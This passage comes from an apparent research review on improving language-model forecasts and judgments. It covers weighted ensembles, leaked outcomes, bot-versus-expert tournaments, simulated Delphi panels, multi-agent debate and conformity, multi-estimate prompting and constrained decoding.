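Douven also found that models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The size of the weights had almost no correlation with accuracy. This fits the idea that the rule uses differences between models instead of favoring the best ones. But the 0.48 correlation is not statistically significant, because with only 15 models it would have to exceed about 0.52. The individual weights are also uncertain, because 160 questions are not many for estimating 15 weights, and models with similar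 forecasts can easily get weights of opposite signs.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested learned weights on far more data and without negative values. They used forecasts from ForecastBench, which collects predictions about unresolved events and scores them later. In each of 16 groups of models, they excluded the strongest model and combined the others in pairs. Their best rule multiplies each forecast by a weight and adds the results. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so the rule can also correct a general lean towards "yes". For example, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, forecasts of 80% and 60% become 58%, which is lower than either.

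In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Only 28% of the 1,121 pairs did so with learned weights, and 6% did with a plain mean. The researchers set the weights on separate questions but identified the successful pairs on the test questions, so a developer choosing one pair in advance could expect less. But they also identified the strongest model on the test questions, which made it harder to beat. With learned weights, a pair beat both of its members 96% of the time, compared with 66% with the mean. Using three models instead of two raised the number of successful groups from 11 to 12, and using four or five brought it back to 11.

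### Outcomes that models had already seen

Douven's older questions show how much leaked outcomes can distort a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a training cutoff of August 2025, by which time 156 of the first 208 questions had resolved. Its forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 70% of those questions, but for only 44% of the 52 that resolved later. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 51%. Four of the five small models had training cutoffs before any of the questions resolved, so their training data could not have included the outcomes.

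| | First 208 questions | 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten larger models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Mean of the five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| How much worse the small models were | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The small models scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the clean questions were not much harder. The larger models lost most of their lead once they could no longer have seen the outcomes. Douven repeated the comparison on only the 48 clean questions from the original 208 and found a gap of 13.4%, a less precise estimate that supports the same conclusion. Even on the full set, with its leaked outcomes, the mean of the larger models did not beat a constant forecast of 50%.

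The order of the individual models changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Ninety-four questions are too few for a stable ranking, and all the models on the list did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so the new order doesn't mean that the small Llama model is the better forecaster.

### Market prices on the same date

Manifold's closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098 on the first 208 questions, compared with 0.266 for the mean of all 15 models. That comparison is unfair to the models, because traders could follow the news until the markets closed. Douven therefore looked up each market's price on the date of each model's training cutoff. The models' scores were still 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's.

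The matching is imperfect for models with late cutoffs, because many questions had already closed by August 2025 and their matched price is the closing price. The model's training data may also include the outcome, but models often learn little about the last few months before their cutoff. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.4, because only 27 of the questions had resolved by its cutoff in September 2024. It scored 0.347, compared with 0.204 for the market on that date.

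When a market had no bets before a model's cutoff, Douven used the opening price set by the market's creator, who sometimes chose it after the cutoff. Excluding the doubtful cases changed the range to 1.40–2.68, and the market still outperformed every model.

Douven argues that this result is compatible with the earlier finding of rough parity. A tournament median combines separate judgements from volunteers, while a market lets informed traders bet repeatedly and respond to each other. The earlier study's sample was also so small that its data are consistent with a difference of 0.08 between models and people.

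### Adding search and several runs

The forecasting systems that now compete with experts read the news before they answer. GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots. According to Metaculus, which got information from the developer, the bot runs several searches in parallel, including news searches and longer research by other models, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. It then forecasts several times and combines the results. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, which all used a single prompt. None reached the top ten, although at least one had in every previous tournament.

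Metaculus also asked ten of its Pro forecasters, who have strong records on the site, to answer 99 of the same questions, and hid their forecasts from the bots. The comparison uses a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, and generally takes the median of each team's forecasts. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

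Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest round, published on 1 December:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
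| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | roughly −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. As with the 31 questions in 2024, that doesn't prove the bots and the Pros are equally good, but the 2026 results are much more informative. The spring interval rules out a gap close to the 20 points of a year earlier. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

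Individual Pros still outperform individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, and in summer four of them did. Bots come closest to the experts as a team, although the evidence that combining them helps is weak. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding weak bots clearly made the team worse, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer, while a team of the ten best scored −0.3.

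ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Alur and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that their system equalled the superforecasters. The system searches news sources, produces several forecasts, has a supervising model reconcile the differences and then applies a statistical correction for the models' usual biases. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put a system from the company Cassi AI at the top of the leaderboard and found no statistically significant difference between it and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the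 final forecast.

The institute, which runs ForecastBench, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, points out another problem in *Not So Fast*. ForecastBench shows systems the current market price on some questions, so a system could score well by copying a good market's prices instead of making its own forecasts. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

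In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had predicted better than the market prices. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen. None was reliably better after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the human forecasters did not clearly beat the market either.

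Search can also leak outcomes when researchers test a system on past events, because web pages may have been updated afterward. In its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting that depend on such tests. The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the events.

Live contests against a wider field have produced similar results. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the leading bots, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose chatbots are about six months behind.

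Alexander is less confident about conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Systems did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and experts whom Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind the best people. Forecasts of AI progress are also weak, and adding human experts may not improve them. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

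## A panel of simulated experts that revises its estimates

The averaging rules in the previous section took each forecast as final. In groups of people, members often hear each other's reasons and change their minds before anyone calculates an average. The best-known procedure for this is the Delphi method. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would produce.

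### The Delphi method with people

A facilitator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who never meet. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and each expert keeps or revises their estimate. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the final estimates as the group's answer.

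Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explained which weakness of committees each feature targets:

| Feature | Weakness it targets |
|---|---|
| Anonymous, separate answers | Whoever talks most sways the group, whether or not they know the subject |
| Feedback through a summary | Irrelevant and repeated remarks bury the useful ones |
| An average instead of a consensus | Members feel pressure to compromise |

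Repeating the questions lets participants learn from each other. Rowe and Wright (2001) add in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that anonymity lets participants change an estimate without losing face.

Rowe and Wright counted studies that compared Delphi with a plain average of independent estimates. Delphi did better in 12, worse in two and equally well in two. But the benefit may come from thinking again rather than from exchanging views. In an experiment Dalkey describes, 23 people answered twenty factual questions, saw feedback and answered again. Another 11 people answered the questions twice with no feedback, and their second answers were as accurate as those of the group that saw feedback. Dalkey concluded that thinking again was a major factor. In another experiment, answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth.

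The type of feedback also matters. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw only the group's average changed their forecasts more than people who saw each other's reasons, but the changes prompted by reasons were more likely to be improvements. Some critics rejected the method altogether. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, Sackman called conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated".

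### One model as five experts and a mediator

A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced everyone involved with a language model. One model plays five experts, each with a different *persona*, a description of a professional background and way of thinking. For questions about melting ice sheets, the personas included a glacier specialist, a climate historian and a numerical modeller. The same model also plays the mediator, who summarises the estimates and arguments without saying whose they are. In round $r$, expert $j$ gives the estimate

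$$\hat q_j^{(r)} = M(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)})$$

where $M$ is the model, $Q$ the question, $E$ the evidence, $\pi_j$ the persona and $F^{(r-1)}$ the mediator's summary of the previous round. There is no summary in the first round, so the five experts can differ only because of their personas and the random draws in sampling. The experiments in the paper cost about $530 in total.

The method is meant to estimate risks whose true probability nobody can observe. To test it, Lorenz and Fritz began with numbers they could check, the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one success rate at a time, showed the panel the others and descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden one.

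| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1: correlation with the true rates | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1: mean error (percentage points) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1: correlation | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.1: mean error | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Mean error of guessing the average of the other rates | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

These are good estimates, and two of the three open models that Lorenz and Fritz tested did about as well. But the correlations on BountyBench are less impressive than they look. Its three types of task have very different success rates, so just guessing the average rate for each type would give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' average correlation was 0.71.

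The estimates depended heavily on the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the identities of the agents and benchmarks, the average correlation within task types fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark made little difference. The panels were therefore relying on what the model had learned about each agent's capability. A panel can get a negative correlation without having the ranking backwards, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that always guessed that average would have a correlation of −1.

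Memorised results could also have produced accurate estimates. Cybench is old enough that the training data may have included some of its results, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its success rates without showing them any others. The mean errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude, about four and three times the panels' errors.

The experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each gave a range of plausible values, and these ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals, but a range that misses the true value more than half the time is still of little use in a risk assessment.

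In each of these accuracy tests, the simulated experts answered only once, without the mediator and without revising their estimates. The high correlations are therefore evidence for averaging five initial answers rather than for the Delphi method.

### Agreement with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz tested the full two-round procedure by repeating three studies of human experts. The questions in those studies have no known answers, so the comparison measures agreement with the experts, not accuracy.

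In the first study, two human panels estimated the same five probabilities and differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from one of the human panels by only 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8. Because the human experts disagreed so much, matching one panel is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

The second study covered ten quantities related to cybersecurity risk. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but not for open-ended counts. For one count, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175.

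In the third study, from 2019, human experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels had medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. Lorenz and Fritz then supplied GPT-5.1's panel with measurements made after the original study, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. Nobody can yet check whether the panel revised its estimates by the right amount.

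Personas had little effect on the estimates. In the first round of the second study, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Each panel saw only its own summary, so the gap between models could be expected to change little. In the first study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude.

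Revision therefore made the experts agree, but their agreement does not show that they had become more accurate. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the spread of the first-round estimates and the disagreement between different models as signs of uncertainty, instead of the final spread.

### An ambiguous question and an outlier that gave way

One question in the second study was about the average ransom that victims of an attack pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started from 30% of that figure, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Their reading was reasonable, because the question covered all successful attacks.

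Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, the text they produced before answering. Claude's calculation appeared only there, not in the rationales it submitted to the panel. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every expert's first estimate at the lowest risk level was within 6% of $550,000.

In the original run, one Claude expert read the question as the human panel did and estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was notably higher. The expert cut its estimate to $275,000, saying, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom," but gave no reason to think that $575,000 was wrong. The experts were anonymous, but the summary still showed where the majority stood, so the pressure to compromise remained. The GPT-5.1 expert in the same position kept its estimate and correctly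 suggested that the others were including the chance of payment in theirs.

### Debate against a plain vote

Much more evidence on revision comes from *multi-agent debate*, in which several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A majority vote usually decides the final answer. Debate normally has no mediator, but its central idea is the same as Delphi's.

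Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether the improvement comes from the debate or the vote. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two or more rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time, the vote on first answers 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote on first answers also used at most a third as many answers as debate.

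For Qwen, the vote's whole lead over the best overall debate format comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate format scored 76%. Without that test, both score about 73%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when the test is excluded.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, a debater's belief is a tally of support for each answer, and the debater adds one to the tally for every answer it hears. Let $p_t$ be the correct answer's share of the tally after round $t$. If all the debaters start with the same beliefs, then on average that share doesn't change:

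$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{tallies after round } t-1] = p_{t-1}$$

Suppose a debater's tally is three for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 60%. It then receives one answer from a copy of itself, which is right 60% of the time. A correct answer raises the belief to 4/6, or 66.7%, and a wrong one lowers it to 3/6, or 50%. The expected belief is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50%, which is still 60%. Mathematicians call a process a martingale when its expected next value equals its current value.

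The proof assumes that debaters count answers without weighing the arguments for them, so it can't show that arguments are useless. If good arguments were more persuasive than bad ones, beliefs would move towards the truth. But in the experiments, the debaters' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts. Hearing the same answers also makes debaters more alike, so there are fewer effective votes at the end than at the start.

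*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate and voting with equal numbers of answers. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, while the vote used nine independent answers. Across 23 small open models and four tasks, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote because the models repeatedly reread each other's answers.

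Ferreira and colleagues also found that some debates grew longer than the model could take in, a fault that could have affected other comparisons. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models simply reconsider their answers, as the 11 people in Dalkey's control group did. Neither a single answer nor an immediate vote shows this. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed on a question, each copy answered it again under three separate conditions.

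| | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.1% | 700 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each copy reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after each copy sees the others' answers | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Vote after each copy sees the others' answers and reasons | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate and reconsidering alone improved on the original vote by exactly the same amount. Reading the others' reasons made the individual copies more accurate on the disputed questions, at 45.9% compared with 42.2% for reconsidering alone. But the majority vote was no more accurate, because relative to reconsidering alone, debate changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the copies had only one round to revise their answers.

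### How often models follow one another

Hao and colleagues' comparison also separates conformity from ordinary instability. On the disputed questions, GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers when it reconsidered without seeing any other answers. Across models, this rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. A study that counted every change during a debate as peer influence would therefore greatly overstate that influence.

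When GPT-4o saw the answers other copies had chosen, without their reasons, it switched to one of them in 29.3% of the cases where reconsideration had not changed its answer. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In a separate test, the researchers controlled how many of the four answers shown to GPT-4o were correct. Its accuracy was 14% with one correct answer, 61% with two and 89% with three. GPT-4o mostly followed the prevailing opinion, which helps only when that opinion is correct.

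Smaller models can conform even more. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates among ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the most extreme case, debaters adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time. Conformity was high even when each debater saw only two others. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each copy correct itself alone, and was no more accurate.

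Conformity also depends on who made the model. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models gave verdicts on moral dilemmas, sometimes one after another. The odds ratio for conforming to verdicts from earlier in the same round was 9.20 for a GPT model, 5.21 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, where 1 means no effect. The opposite happened with the ransom question, where Claude's outlier gave way and GPT-5.1's did not, so a model that conforms on one task may not conform on another.

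Newer models seem to rarely change their positions when they debate matters of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. The models chose the same option at the end as at the start in 92% to 97% of comparisons. How much they said they agreed depended mainly on the instructions. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. A developer who judged a debate by how much the models said they agreed would mostly be measuring the tone of the prompt. These questions have no correct answers, so Qian's results can't show whether the models were right to keep their positions.

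### Personas and different models as sources of diversity

If copies of one model are too similar to gain much from debate, giving them different personas might help. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with eccentric personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they picked the three personas that were furthest apart in its internal representations. Average accuracy in debate fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Teams with three nearly identical personas did even worse, losing 4 to 7 points on three of the tasks. The loss of accuracy therefore came from playing a character at all, and variety offset part of it.

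Professional roles may be more useful. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor and psychologist, the accuracy of the copies' vote on medical questions rose from 79.4% to 82.4%, and that of their best debate rose from 81.6% to 84.2%. On school mathematics, the vote's accuracy was almost the same with similar roles (93.7%) as without them (94.0%).

Discussion has produced its best results when the models are different. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar. The three models then discussed their estimates in short messages, for up to ten rounds, until they agreed on a number. The average of their original estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the agreed number by a factor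 of about 2.5. Discussion also gave more accurate results than letting the models see each other's numbers and revise their own without talking.

A discussion takes more computation than three separate estimates, but collecting more estimates would not have matched its accuracy. The average of 12 agreed numbers was more accurate than the average of 36 independent ones. Discussion therefore seems to have reduced some of the error that the models share, which averaging can't do. It also improved the models' ratings of 100 research papers, judged against the decisions of human reviewers, and their forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup. Discussion did not help with the disks or the papers when it was between three copies of one model.

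Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran a test closer to Delphi, in which three models forecast 202 events, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then revised once. They scored the median forecast by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro working from the same background information, revision reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481. That is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. When each model had different information, the improvement was similar but not statistically significant. Groups of three identical models got slightly worse after revising, though this could be chance.

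The one significant result had a p-value of 0.017, but the researchers ran four such tests without adjusting for the number of tests. A strict adjustment would require a value below 0.0125. The evidence that revision improves forecasts is therefore weak, although it is consistent with the jar experiment.

Mixed teams have not done as well on questions with a fixed set of answers. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models on four tasks. Debate scored 88.4%, while a vote on nine independent answers from the same three models scored 89.4% on the same budget. The mixed teams did overturn 64% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical copies. A modified form of debate in *Remember and Reweight* (2026) beat a vote on nine answers with the same number of calls. But it also gave the models a memory of earlier experience and weighted their answers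 by confidence, so the gain may not have come from the debate itself.

Each panel in Lorenz and Fritz's study used a single model for all five experts. In both the jar experiment and the forecasting test, panels of this kind gained nothing from discussion. A panel that combined GPT-5.1 and Claude would have a better chance of benefiting from the second round. Comparing its estimates of the benchmark success rates with those of a panel that answered twice without feedback would show whether the mediator's summary improves accuracy or only increases agreement.

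## Changing the form in which an answer is requested

A simulated Delphi panel takes many calls to a model. Another form of structured elicitation needs fewer calls because it changes only the request. The user might ask for several estimates instead of one, choose a different rating scale, or require a fixed layout. Asking for several estimates is an idea from psychology, where some experiments have found that the average of several guesses from one person is more accurate than a single guess. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether this also helps when a language model writes all its guesses in one reply.

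### Five estimates in one reply

One of Jhang's items describes Tomasz, a 34-year-old who spends nearly every weekend hiking and lists every bird species he sees. How likely is it that he works as a long-distance truck driver and is also a member of a birdwatching club? When Jhang asked for one number, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. In a separate call, Jhang asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model thought that estimate was:

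| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.075% |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.300% |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.600% |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.450% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.500% |
| Weighted mean | | 1.925% |

The two answers are practically the same. Jhang chose this item to show the procedure, so it gives little evidence of how the formats usually compare.

When a model gives five estimates in one reply, it computes each one from a text that already contains the earlier ones, so the estimates are not independent. In the example, each estimate is a little higher than the one before. If the model is wrong about how many truck drivers watch birds, all five estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

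### Tests of five known biases

Jhang compared the two formats on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, with low and high reasoning effort. The tests covered five biases that psychologists have found in people:

| Bias | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimate a quantity after seeing a number 50% above the truth or a third below it |
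| Hindsight | Judge how likely an event was beforehand, after learning that it happened |
| Base rates | Work out how likely a condition is after a positive result, given how common the condition is |
| Conjunction | Rate "A and B", which can't be more likely than B alone |
| Defaults | Judge which of two options is better when one has a random "current choice" or "default" label |

Before collecting the main data, Jhang preregistered 45 tests and set the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which was 5 percentage points for most probability measures. Eleven were confirmed. At least six of those concern how models behave when they give a single number, so they don't show whether five estimates are better.

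Only one confirmed effect was clearly larger than the preset minimum, and it was harmful. Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b's average error rose by 10.7 points. One possible reason is that a weighted mean can reach 100% only if every estimate with any weight is 100%, so a model that spreads out its estimates will always end up too low. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same test fell by 4.2 points.

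The hindsight results were the reverse of what psychologists find in people, who tend to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. When Gemini Flash with high effort had to ignore an outcome it knew, it rated that outcome 4.0 points less likely than when it had not known it. With five estimates, it rated the outcome 0.5 points more likely, which nearly removed the overcorrection, though the effect of the new format was again below the preset minimum.

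For anchoring, Jhang used an index that is 0 if a model ignores the number it has seen and 1 if its estimates move fully in proportion to that number:

$$\frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high number})-\ln(\text{estimate after low number})}{\ln(\text{high number})-\ln(\text{low number})}$$

When the number came from a random generator, asking for five estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. A format that helps one model may therefore not help another, although neither change was among the confirmed tests.

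In the four confirmed tests on conjunctions, models rated "A and B" 2.3 to 3.4 points lower relative to B when they gave all the probabilities in one reply than when they gave each in a separate call. This gives some support for asking linked questions together. However, in at least two of the four set-ups, models already rated "A and B" below B on average when asked separately, so the result does not show that they contradicted themselves less often.

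No test of defaults was confirmed. Jhang dropped the base-rate tests from the preregistered list because the models' single answers were generally almost exactly right already. An example of a base-rate problem is working out the chance that someone who tests positive has a condition. If 10% of people have the condition, and the test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of everyone else, the chance is 50%.

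### Asking for weights and using them

The first experiment had combined asking for weights with using them in the average. A later preregistered experiment separated the two. It used four models that had not contributed to the 45 tests. The questions had exact answers. Some required updating a probability given new evidence. Others asked for the overall success rate of two groups, and gave the groups' success rates in one version and their failure rates in the other.

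| Request | Error on updating a probability | Error on combining groups | Gap between success and failure wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate, with the arithmetic written out | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points. For the replies that included weights, Jhang also compared the weighted mean of the estimates with their plain mean. Weighting lowered the three measures by only 0.05 to 0.07 points. The harm therefore came almost entirely from the request, which led the models to write worse estimates, rather than from how Jhang averaged them.

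Weighted estimates had a lower average error than a single estimate on combining groups, but only because of one model. The error of Google's Gemma 4 fell by 31.5 points, and without that model the average error would have risen by 2.8 points. Writing out the arithmetic worked far better than any set of estimates, but this isn't possible for a question that has no formula, like the one about Tomasz.

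Jhang also tested a requirement like the one in the rain forecast, where the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 100%. With three options, the average error was 8.7 points when the prompt included this requirement, and 7.4 points when the prompt left it out and Jhang rescaled the answers afterwards. Even when told to make the probabilities add up to 100%, the models gave totals that averaged 102.6%. Rescaling did not significantly improve how often they gave the highest probability to the correct option.

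Changing the scale had a more misleading effect, because it reduced copying from the question but made answers less accurate. On a scale of 0 to 100, 31% of replies to questions stated in percentages repeated a number from the question. On scales of 0 to 13 and 0 to 15, only about 1% did, partly because large numbers no longer fitted the scale, and the average error rose by 6.8 points.

### How constrained decoding works

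Other requests fix the layout of a reply so that software can read it. A common layout is JSON, which gives each piece of information a label. A reply to the earlier problem about leftover eggs might label the working "reason" and the number 18 "answer". A model asked for JSON may still add an introduction or leave out a bracket, and the software then can't find the answer.

*Constrained decoding* prevents this by controlling which tokens the model can write:

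1. The developer writes a grammar or schema, which is a set of rules for a valid reply.
2. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token as usual.
3. The software sets the probability to zero for every token that would break the rules.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, then picks a token from them.
5. It repeats the process until the reply is complete.

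If $p(t)$ is a token's original probability and $V$ is the set of tokens that the rules allow, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p'(t)=\frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s\in V}p(s)}$$

Suppose the answer field must contain a whole number, and the model gives a probability of 50% to "18", 20% to "26" and 30% to "about". The software removes "about", which leaves 71% for "18" and 29% for "26". If the model had given "26" a higher probability than "18", the result would probably be a correctly formatted wrong answer, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema". The format rules guarantee that software can read the answer, which also makes votes easier to count, but they do not check whether the answer is true.

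Format rules can still improve accuracy in some cases. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that if the model has already finished its reasoning and the rules allow the correct answer, constraining the answer can't make the correct one less likely. The constraint divides each allowed option's probability by the total for all allowed options, and because that total is at most 100%, none of the probabilities can shrink. If the rules exclude the correct answer, the model can never give it. The proof doesn't cover rules that apply while the model is still reasoning.

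### Do format limits harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the argument over whether fixed formats make models reason worse. It tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks but often raised them on classification. On one reasoning task, joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. At least part of the loss on that task came from the order of the fields, which a developer can change.

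In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that works on structured generation, argued that the comparison was unfair. According to Kurt, one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or explaining what the tool was or which fields to fill in. Kurt reran three tasks with better prompts on one of the same models, Llama 3 8B. Structured replies scored higher than unstructured ones on all three: 78% against 77% on school arithmetic, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The last-letter test had 150 questions, so the gain there was about six more correct answers.

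Kurt also showed that the score depends heavily on how the answer is extracted from the reply. The same recorded last-letter replies scored 35% with a strict search for the expected phrase, 57% with the second model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, and 61% with a more flexible search. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), a third analysis, agreed that the original study had major flaws but, as its title suggests, did not dismiss the study's conclusion.

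Later studies separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. On the three reasoning tests, the six open models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

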